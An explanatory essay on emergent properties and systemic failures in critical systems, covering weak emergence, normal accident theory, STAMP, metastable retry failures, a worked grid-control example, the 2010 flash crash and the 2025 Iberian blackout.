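# Emergent Properties of AI in Critical Systems: Predicting, Preventing and Tracing Failures

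## What are emergent properties, and what makes a failure systemic?

An emergent property is a property of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that no part has alone. Examples are the shape of a flock, which no single bird has, and the price in a market, which no single trader has. Engineers study emergent properties partly because some are harmful. A power grid, a stock market or a fleet of vehicles can fail because of how its parts interact, even when inspectors find nothing broken afterwards. Work on such failures draws on safety engineering, the science of complex systems and philosophy, and now also on machine learning, because AI models have begun to control equipment, trade, and pass work to one another.

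A traffic jam that forms without an accident is an everyday example. In 2008 physicists in Japan reported an experiment in which 22 drivers tried to go round a 230-metre circular track at a steady 30 km/h. The track had no junctions or narrow stretches. The cars moved freely at first, but drivers always vary their speed slightly as they keep their distance, and these small differences began to add up. When one driver slowed, the driver behind braked a little harder, and so on until some cars stopped. The jam then moved backwards round the track, as jams on highways do.

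Some traffic engineers had argued that a bottleneck causes every jam, and that a "phantom" jam is one whose cause nobody has looked far enough to find. The ring had no bottleneck, but its cars were slow. Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues (2025) experimented at real highway speeds by creating a "virtual ring" on a straight road. An automated car led a line of vehicles and responded, over a radio link, to the last car in the line as if that car were just ahead of it. The researchers were looking for bistability, in which traffic at the same density can either keep flowing or fall into stop-and-go waves, depending on the size of the disturbance.

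A component failure occurs when a part does not do what its specification says, and no car on the Japanese track failed in this way. A systemic failure is a harmful outcome of the interaction between parts, and it can arise even when every part meets its specification. A broken part can still trigger one, as when a stalled car starts a jam that continues after the car is towed away. Whether a part has failed depends on its specification. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late to avoid the car in front. The brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

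### Basic terms

A critical application is a use in which failure can kill or injure people or cut off an essential service, such as power, transport, payments or medical care. This is a little wider than the usual definition of a safety-critical system. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) applies that label to systems whose malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment, and lists reactor controls, ventilators, train brakes and emergency call systems. The wider definition also covers a payment network whose failure for two days may injure nobody directly but would stop people from buying food.

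An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it take actions, receive the results and continue. A multi-agent system is several AI agents that act in a shared environment or on a shared task. For example, the trading agents of two firms form a multi-agent system when they trade on the same market, even if neither firm knows about the other. Usage of these terms is unsettled. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a February 2026 OECD working paper, compares the definitions in use. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the paper, "agentic AI" generally means several agents that coordinate, which would exclude agents that interact without coordinating.

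The word "systemic" has a different meaning in regulation. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for threats, such as those to public health, security or fundamental rights, whose harms can spread rapidly. The Act presumes such a risk in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act's term concerns the scale of the harm, whereas "systemic failure" concerns how the harm arises and includes failures as small as a jam of 22 cars.

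Predictability is how well someone can state a system's behaviour, or bounds on it, before it occurs. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how an outcome came about and which factors made a difference. A system can have some of one and little of the other. Nobody could have predicted which driver on the ring would start the jam. Film from above might let an analyst trace the wave back to the first driver who braked, but identifying that driver would explain little, since on so crowded a track another driver would probably have done the same a moment later. The companion report on AI agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also separates these matters, listing traceable identity, auditability and multi-agent stability as distinct principles among its ten.

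### Weak and strong emergence

The traffic jam depends entirely on the drivers, yet it moves backwards while every one of them is trying to go forwards. Philosophers have long been suspicious of the idea that something can consist only of its parts and still behave independently of them. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) addresses this puzzle for systems whose parts change state according to a fixed rule, usually a local one in which each part responds to its neighbours. A large-scale feature of such a system is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, such as the starting positions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly and observing the result. The parts and their rule still determine everything the system does, including its weakly emergent features.

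Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. Some starting patterns are easy to predict, such as a two-by-two block, which never changes. The R pentomino, a pattern of only five living cells, churns and throws off debris, and nobody can tell by inspecting the rule whether it will grow forever. People had to run it to find out that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau admits he knows of no proof that a shortcut is impossible here, so the claim that the pattern has to be run rests on nobody having found one.

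Weakly emergent features can still follow dependable laws. By running many random grids, one can measure how often a "glider", a small pattern that moves diagonally, appears early on. Bedau also describes a simulated population of organisms that carried a gene for their own mutation rate. Selection drove the rate down into a narrow band. When the experimenters scrambled every organism's other genes, the rate rose, then fell back as the population recovered. People generally find such regularities by watching many runs rather than by deducing them from the rule.

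Strong emergence is a bolder idea. In the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's version, which Bedau criticises, the whole has a property that acts downward on the parts with a causal power beyond anything the parts do to each other. A strongly emergent traffic jam would slow a car by some means other than the car in front. Bedau calls this "uncomfortably like magic" and finds no active research programme that uses it. Engineers don't need it either to explain failures in grids, markets and software.

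*Strengthening Weak Emergence*, which offers its own metaphysical reading of weak emergence, records Wilson's 2013 objection that "not derivable except by simulation" describes the limits of human knowledge and tells us nothing about the system. Bedau had tried to answer this in advance by arguing that even a calculator of superhuman speed would have to simulate. Engineers don't need to settle the dispute, since people with ordinary computers must simulate either way. The breadth of the definition is a bigger problem for them. A knife's ability to slice bread might well be weakly emergent from its molecules, and Bedau accepts that weakly emergent properties are the rule in complex systems. Calling a behaviour emergent therefore tells us very little about whether it is dangerous, or even surprising.

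### Why safety belongs to the whole system

Safety is itself an emergent property, on Leveson's account, and reliability is not. She explains the difference with a valve. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions, and a technician can establish that for a valve on a bench. Nobody can establish the valve's safety there, because the danger depends on what flows through it and on what the rest of the plant is doing when it opens. (She concedes in a footnote that heat or magnetic interference can affect a part's reliability too, so the contrast is slightly too clean.)

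An entire system can also have either safety or reliability without the other. A chemical plant that runs for years without a stoppage while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A railway signal that turns red at any fault in its own circuit will delay trains unnecessarily, perhaps often, but hurt nobody, so it is safe despite being unreliable. Engineers call this kind of design fail-safe. Some critical applications cannot use one, because systems such as ventilators and power grids have no harmless way to stop. For these systems, a loss of reliability is also a loss of safety.

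Leveson argues that designers should focus less on failures and more on safety constraints, which are conditions the whole system must always meet to prevent harm. For example, train doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform. Constraints can conflict, as this one does with the requirement that the doors open anywhere in an emergency.

Aviation suggests that work on individual parts is still worthwhile. The National Academies describe a design process that often gives each subsystem and component its own risk target, and they put the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flight sectors. At that rate, a person could fly every day for roughly 25,000 years before a fatal accident. They consider a system safe when its risk falls below what society will tolerate, which is never zero. Leveson disagrees with this approach less than it may seem. In a column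 for Communications of the ACM, she accepts that engineers can usually trace a hazard of the whole system down to the behaviour of its parts, but denies that checking the safety of each part shows that the whole is safe. Targets for parts therefore make sense once someone has derived them from an analysis of the whole system.

### Two meanings of "emergent" in writing on AI

In machine learning, "emergent" usually describes what a single model can do. An emergent ability is one that larger or later models show and smaller or earlier ones appear to lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a working test for one common case, in which a model performs a task from a few examples. The ability counts as emergent if scores stay at chance level up to a certain scale and then climb well above it. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or result from how the tests are scored.

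Other writers use "emergent" to describe what happens when models, people and machines interact. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses it for the behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, agents that trade electricity on a smart grid behave like a herd and make the market volatile.

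An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack, while an emergent property is one that a system's own parts lack. The trading agents could upset the market without any of them gaining a new ability, and a new ability can appear in a model that runs alone. So even a thorough test of a single model may reveal its abilities but miss what a thousand copies of it do together.

The term "emergence" also has a vaguer use. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, collects descriptions of emergence in AI as "magic" and "alchemy", and as the first signs of a mind of its own. Kim counters that a trained network computes numbers from other numbers. A single artificial neuron cannot make the network's predictions, much as a single brick gives no shelter. The predictions are emergent in the weak sense, which does not imply that the network has a will or personality. Kim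 worries that talk of emergent agency distracts lawyers from the people whose choices shaped the system. The essay deals with individual networks, though, so the effects that many networks have on one another need a separate analysis.

Even for individual networks, specialists disagree about what should count as emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, consider most uses of the term in machine learning too loose. They point out that emergence in physics requires a simpler description to take over, as when engineers predict the flow of a fluid from bulk quantities such as pressure and ignore the molecules, but does not require a sudden jump. By this standard, a claim of emergence in a language model would need evidence of a comparable reorganisation inside the network, which a steep benchmark curve does not provide. *Emergent Abilities in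 Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that this standard challenges most of the existing literature. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues instead that abilities that come from the cooperation of many simple units in a sensitive, nonlinear network are emergent in the same sense as phenomena in chemistry or biology, however the argument over metrics is resolved.

Whether an ability of a large network counts as emergent depends largely on the definition. Many abilities seem to pass Bedau's test, because nobody knows how to derive them without training or running the network. Most have yet to pass Krakauer and colleagues' test. An operator cannot use either test to determine whether it is safe to connect the network to a power station.

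### What "unpredictable" can mean

People who call a system unpredictable may mean that no method could ever give the answer. This has been proven for one question about the Game of Life. Its patterns can form a universal computer, and no program can decide for every program whether it will ever halt, so no procedure can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. This result covers all patterns over unlimited time, and one can still find out what a particular pattern does in its next thousand steps.

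Far more often, prediction is possible but impractical. Simulating further ahead takes more computation, and a blackout forecast is useless if it arrives after the blackout. Predicting some systems also requires impossibly exact data. Havlík cites a finding that changing a single starting weight of a neural network by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the result as much as choosing new random values for all the weights. Grids and markets are also continually affected by outside influences such as weather, customers and news. A forecaster would need to know all of these influences beforehand, which is why Bedau calls open systems predictable only "in principle".

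Or perhaps nobody has modelled the interaction yet. Kim lists incomplete knowledge of the rules among the ordinary reasons complex systems surprise people. In a Communications of the ACM column, Leveson similarly complains that simulators can test only the situations engineers thought to include. More research can fill these gaps in knowledge, but it won't make a demanding computation easier.

When we can't predict exactly how events will unfold, we may still be able to make a less detailed prediction. Nobody can name the driver who will start the next phantom jam, but according to measurements on Japanese highways, free-flowing traffic becomes unstable at nearly 25 cars per kilometre, and a road authority can act on that figure. Some precautions require even less prediction. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that a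 shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without first predicting every way the ship might sink.

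## How can a system fail when every part works as designed?

The remark about lifeboats belongs to a long argument over whether anyone can prevent accidents in the most complex technology. The argument began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Charles Perrow, an organisational theorist, wrote a paper for the President's Commission on the accident, then published *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however hard people try to avoid them, because of how their parts fit together.

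### Perrow's normal accidents

In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow traces Three Mile Island to four failures, one of them in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the core melted.

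Perrow blames such accidents on two features, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage has a good deal of this complexity, since trouble late in the process can reappear near the start. An assembly line has very little. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance passes from part to part too fast for anyone to stop or absorb it. Perrow's signs of tight coupling include steps that cannot wait, a fixed order of work, and little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

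A system can be tightly coupled without being complex, or complex without being tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When it breaks, nobody can hold the water back, but the failure is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Perrow worried about systems with both features, such as nuclear plants, where small failures combine in ways that confuse the operators and the effects spread before they can work out what is happening. Such systems are also hard to manage, because fast-moving trouble requires central control, while puzzling trouble requires people on the spot who are free to improvise. Perrow saw no way to have both without a massive redesign. Where the possible catastrophe was large enough, he wanted society to abandon the system, shrink it or rebuild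 it in a simpler and more loosely coupled form.

Perrow called some accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare. He excluded most of the famous disasters, attributing Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, complains that the theory therefore covers only a very small category of accidents. Perrow's accidents also start with something breaking, even if only a small part, but Dulac and colleagues point out that parts in perfect working order can interact dangerously too. The theory remains popular despite these criticisms, and Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply it to AI in tightly coupled infrastructure.

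### The reply from high-reliability researchers

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others answered Perrow by pointing to organisations that do dangerous, fast-moving work with very few accidents. They studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. They credited the low accident rates to habits such as a preoccupation with failure, distrust of simple explanations and deference to whoever has the relevant expertise. They also thought front-line workers should be free to depart from a foolish rule in a crisis.

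Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the high-reliability researchers misdescribed what they saw. They say air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling between its parts. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct mistakes. Similarly, an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and a co-author had themselves written that staff in such organisations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which Leveson and colleagues take to be the opposite of interactive complexity.

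If that is right, these safe organisations support Perrow's theory, because they avoid the features he warned about. This argument is less convincing for electricity grids, which Perrow classed as tightly coupled and whose operators can't delay a disturbance.

Roberts's criterion for a highly reliable organisation doesn't help much either. She asked how often an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and counted it as highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous activity could go wrong at every second of the day, so nearly every organisation would pass. Records of near misses are just as ambiguous. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected alarming near misses from the handling of US nuclear weapons and sided with Perrow, but Leveson and colleagues observe that the same cases could be evidence of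 either luck or robust defences.

### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

Settling the dispute with data would require measuring Perrow's two variables, but he provided no scale for either. He placed whole industries on a chart by judgement, and admitted that he might have inferred their positions from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity".

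Leveson and colleagues find that the chart predicts accidents poorly. It puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years and airliners very rarely crash. Mining has historically been very dangerous but sits low on the chart. One reason is that the chart ignores how much harm a system could do. Even a very complicated bakery cannot release toxic gas over a town. Another is that designs differ within an industry. For example, the chart treats space missions as tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs.

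Even perfect measurements might not show whether normal accident theory is correct. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes that a record without accidents never rules out a future normal accident, and that an analyst can often choose the system's boundary so that a given accident does or does not count as normal.

According to *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), there had been very few tests of the theory since Perrow's book came out. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's available resources and its reliability. Wolf associates resource availability with coupling, so the finding supports the theory somewhat. But slack in resources is only one of Perrow's signs of loose coupling, and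 a reliable refinery may still be unsafe. For now, complexity and coupling seem more useful for questioning a particular design than for forecasting accident rates.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she introduced in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Most older models describe an accident as a chain of events, usually including a broken part or a human error, which engineers try to break with stronger parts or extra barriers. She shows what this can miss with an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of water to the condenser that cooled it. Its programmers had been told to make it hold every setting steady and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. When it received a signal that a gearbox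 was low on oil, it did as programmed. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

More dependable parts would not have prevented the accident. In STAMP, it happened because nobody had enforced a safety constraint, which might be that the reactor must never contain active catalyst without enough cooling. The basic unit of STAMP is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a physical process, and sensors return information about the results. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its current picture of the state of the process. That picture can be wrong from the start or become wrong because feedback is incorrect, missing or late.

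Managers and regulators are controllers too, so an analyst can follow the control loops from a valve up to a government ministry. An AI agent that repairs faults in an online service is also a controller. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects such repairs to make some future incident worse.

Protective equipment can contribute to such an accident. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson applies the STAMP model to the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. An automatic system there shut an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, but this trapped the gas that was raising the pressure. Leveson measures risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. This lets her treat broken and working parts in the same way, which Perrow's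 normal accident theory does not do. But after almost any accident an analyst can name a constraint that nobody enforced, so STAMP is no easier to refute than Perrow's theory. Its value depends on whether engineers who use it, for instance through the hazard-analysis method STPA, find dangers beforehand that they would otherwise have missed.

### Delayed feedback and redistributed load

Neither theory explains in detail how a disturbance grows as it passes between working parts. Delay is one common cause. Someone in an unfamiliar shower turns up the heat, feels no change because the hot water is still in the pipe, and turns the tap further. When scalding water arrives, they turn the tap too far the other way. The tap and the pipe both work, but each correction is based on a temperature that has since changed. If a system is swinging back and forth and a correction arrives half a swing late,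 the correction pushes the system in the direction it is already moving and makes the swing larger. Smaller corrections reduce this danger but also slow the recovery from a real disturbance.

Load can also move from one part to others that cannot carry it. Imagine four power lines that share a load equally. Each carries 80 units and has a safety switch that disconnects it above 100. If a falling tree takes out one line, the other three must carry 320 units between them, or about 107 each. Their switches disconnect them, as they should, and the area goes dark. Had each line carried 70 units at the start, the survivors would have had about 93 each and stayed on. With four equal lines the dividing point is 75 per cent of capacity, so the danger depends on how heavily the operators load the lines together. (Electricity in a real grid doesn't divide so evenly, and a single line may take most of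 the extra load.)

The same thing happens in computing. Many services keep a cache, a store of recent answers, so the main database doesn't have to work them out again. If the cache normally handles 90 of every 100 requests and drops to 80, the database's work doubles even though users are sending no more requests than before. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes an outage at the messaging company Slack in which the overloaded database prevented the cache from refilling, which kept the database overloaded.

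### Overload that persists after its trigger has gone

Computer scientists call it a metastable failure when a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the shock ends. The usual cause is retries. A program that gets no answer to a request in time sends it again, which is sensible if the first message was lost.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated the simplest case in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*. The server could answer 10 requests a second on average, and 9.5 arrived. Senders that got no answer within nine seconds retried up to three times. Arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then returned to 9.5. The queue filled during the surge and was still full 600 seconds after it ended.

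Once about 100 requests are waiting, a new one waits roughly ten seconds. That is longer than the sender's limit, so the sender submits a second copy while the first stays in the queue. The server still spends time answering the first copy, though nobody is waiting for that answer. This lengthens the queue, so more requests time out. At worst, each request is sent four times, and a server that can handle 10 requests a second receives 38. Without retries, the spare capacity of half a request a second would have cleared a queue of 100 in a little over three minutes.

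*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model with a capacity of 35 requests per time step, a normal load of 30 and a retry every four steps. The modeled system recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog grew without limit, even though the load had returned to 30. This resembles the bistability that Szaksz and colleagues looked for in highway traffic.

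Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute the failure to how the parts interact. Each part responds to a shock with a correction meant to stabilize it, but that correction destabilizes another part. They add that the retry storm could die out with no change in capacity if the server handled original requests before retries. They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling, so a metastable failure need not look like an overload.

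These failures also occur outside simulations. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, more than half of which were sustained by retries. The study also classed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade as metastable. Alvaro and colleagues consider such failures rare, but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note repeated reports that operators could end them only with drastic steps, such as restarting the whole system or cutting off communication between its parts.

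### Common cause

Engineers usually guard against a broken part by installing a spare. This works well if the two fail independently, but a common cause can disable both. On Challenger, a second rubber O-ring backed up the first in a joint of the booster rocket, but the first ring's failure led to the second's. Leveson and colleagues add that the spare ring also made things worse by helping to persuade managers that a cold-weather launch would be safe.

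A spare or safeguard can also create new interactions. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. On an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem found in flight tests came from the program that managed the two versions, while the control software itself worked perfectly. Such cases were central to Perrow's pessimism because he thought that efforts to make complex systems safer mostly made them more complex. Leveson and colleagues agree with him about redundancy but reply that engineers have other options, many of which simplify a design.

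A second copy of a program does not protect against mistakes in that program, because both copies will make the same mistakes on the same input. Copies can also cause harm when the program has no mistakes. If a thousand devices follow the same rule and receive the same signal, they will all act at the same moment, and their combined effect may be harmful even if each device's action would be harmless alone.

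### A worked example: 120 devices on one grid

A small calculation shows how. Suppose a power grid should run at a fixed frequency, and let x be its deviation from it. N identical devices, perhaps home batteries, are connected to the grid. Each device's specification requires only that, at regular intervals, it read x and supply or absorb just enough power to remove a fraction k of the deviation.

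One device changes the deviation by −kx. All N devices take the same reading and act together, so they change it by −Nkx, and

next deviation = x − Nkx = (1 − Nk)x.

Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − Nk, so after n steps it equals (1 − Nk)ⁿ times its starting value. The deviation shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires 0 < Nk < 2. With k = 0.02, that allows up to 99 devices. The table starts from a deviation of 0.1.

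| Devices (N) | Factor (1 − Nk) | After one step | Size after ten steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.082 | shrinks slowly |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | gone in one step |
| 75 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.0001 | overshoots, then dies away |
| 100 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | oscillates for ever |
| 120 | −1.4 | −0.14 | 2.9 | oscillates and grows |

Each added device helps until there are 50. Beyond that number, the devices jointly overcorrect and the frequency swings past its target. A disturbance still fades with 99 devices, but it grows with 101. With 120, a deviation of 0.1 becomes −0.14, then 0.196, then −0.274, and after ten steps it is about 29 times its original size. Every device has removed 2 per cent of the last reading at each step, and a technician who tested any of them alone would have seen the deviation shrink.

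This failure is emergent in the ordinary sense but not in Bedau's weak sense, because one line of algebra predicts it. It also involves hardly any interactive complexity. Tight coupling is enough to cause it, which suggests that working parts can produce a failure without both of Perrow's features. Leveson's model fits better. The missing safety constraint is that Nk must stay below 2, and no device can enforce it because none has any information about N. The manufacturer may not know N either, if customers keep buying batteries.

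The example is a thought experiment with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and it leaves out most of what happens on a real grid. The heavy rotating machines in power stations resist changes in frequency, and other controllers act at the same time. Batteries have a maximum output, which would limit the swings. Long before the last row of the table, protective switches would disconnect generators or customers, and the problem would then be redistributed load. Demand also changes from moment to moment, sensors make errors, and devices from different makers would have different values of k.

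Timing matters most. The model assumes that all the devices act at once on the same reading. If the 120 devices took turns and each used a fresh reading, a single round would remove about 91 per cent of the deviation. Longer delays make the deviation more likely to persist. If every device used the reading before last, even 50 devices would be enough to stop it from dying away. After two readings of 0.1, the deviation would run through 0, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and then repeat.

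## Which failures of real critical systems took this form?

Unlike the example of the 120 batteries, real failures mix several mechanisms, and investigators often find that some part also fell short of its specification. Regulators or operators have published detailed accounts of four such failures: the 2010 "flash crash" in the US stock market, the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud service, and the stalling of driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025. The halt to US air traffic in November 2026 is a borderline case because it began with the installation of one device at one remote site.

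### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points but closed only 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Fears about Greek government debt had already unsettled traders. At 2:32 pm New York time, an investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The investor was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed.

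A simple program handled the sale. It was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, whatever the price. A busy market can usually absorb a large sale without much effect on the price, so the rule made some sense. But a market can also look busy because traders are passing the same contracts around.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, which slowed the fall. But they rarely hold a position for long, and soon they were selling too. In the four minutes from 2:41, the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent. The regulators' report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, describes a "hot potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but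 added only about 200 to their holdings. Buy orders had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million, and the index fell another 1.7 per cent.

This burst of trading created a feedback loop, because the program sold in proportion to volume. Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the extra volume sped up the original sale and probably increased its effect on the price. An example with invented numbers shows how strong such a loop can be. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands h times within a minute. It then adds h to the volume, and the program sells 0.09h more contracts in the next minute, which add to the volume in turn. If 0.09h is below 1, the program sells 1/(1 − 0.09h) times as fast as it would without the feedback. That is 10 per cent faster if h is 1 and about 80 per cent faster if h is 5. If h is 12, the program sells faster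 every minute until it runs out of contracts.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to recover. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had stopped trading, as designed, because prices were moving abnormally, and a few shares traded for a cent or for $100,000. The official account describes ordinary automation and does not attribute any part of the crash to AI.

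The two regulators responsible, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), needed nearly five months to explain those few minutes on 6 May 2010, despite having plenty of data. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and their main findings to 30 September. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) quotes the SEC as saying it analysed trades in over 19 billion shares, along with the best prices on offer for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day.

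Researchers have since challenged the official account's emphasis on the one large sale. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that, well before the crash, trading had become unusually risky for market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell. They thought their measure of this risk could have given a warning. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko replied that the measure peaked only after the crash. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen pointed to a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line. Kyle's slides also complicate the case against high-frequency traders, since human market makers also hold positions briefly and sell to escape losses.

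In 2015, five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. The CFTC held that his orders had contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers on the day of the crash, though the 2010 report had not mentioned him. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year, but his plea does not establish how much his orders affected the market that afternoon.

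### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage on their grid rose too high. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Power lines that carry little current produce reactive power, which raises the voltage.

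ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30 that morning. Later, power began to oscillate across the grid. The French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations with measures they had agreed in advance. These measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. During the oscillations the voltage had at times been too low, and operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Staff switched the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use.

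At 12:32:57 a transformer tripped and 355 megawatts of generation in Granada disconnected from the grid. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. Most of these were wind and solar plants. Generators disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment, but these had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage for those that remained. By 12:33:19 the Iberian Peninsula was losing synchronization with the rest of the European grid, and by 12:33:21 its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The blackout was complete at 12:33:29, according to Digital Substation, 32 seconds after the first large loss.

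Two safeguards did little to help. According to Digital Substation, the operators' calculations that morning had rated the grid "N-1 secure", meaning it could lose any single line or power station and keep running. That test doesn't cover a single voltage rise that can cause many generators to disconnect. Both countries' emergency plans then cut off customers automatically, but this is a remedy for too little generation and could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain's grid was not fully restored until 4 am the next day.

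The blackout combined a cascade and a feedback loop with failures to meet specifications. ENTSO-E found that some conventional power stations strayed further from their reactive power targets than the rules allowed, and faced no financial consequence for it. Many protective devices also had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the system's needs. Many wind and solar plants complied with the rules but kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond to the voltage. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines where Portugal allowed 420, so Spain's limit was close to the voltage at which generators disconnect.

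Explaining the Iberian blackout took about 11 months. A Spanish government committee had already blamed a cascade with several causes, according to WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*. ENTSO-E's panel issued a factual report in October 2025, when some disconnections remained unexplained, and its final report on 20 March 2026. In an accompanying statement, ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to "many interacting factors" and calls it the first of its kind. None of the factors it lists involves AI. The generators' protective devices were simple automation, and people switched the reactors.

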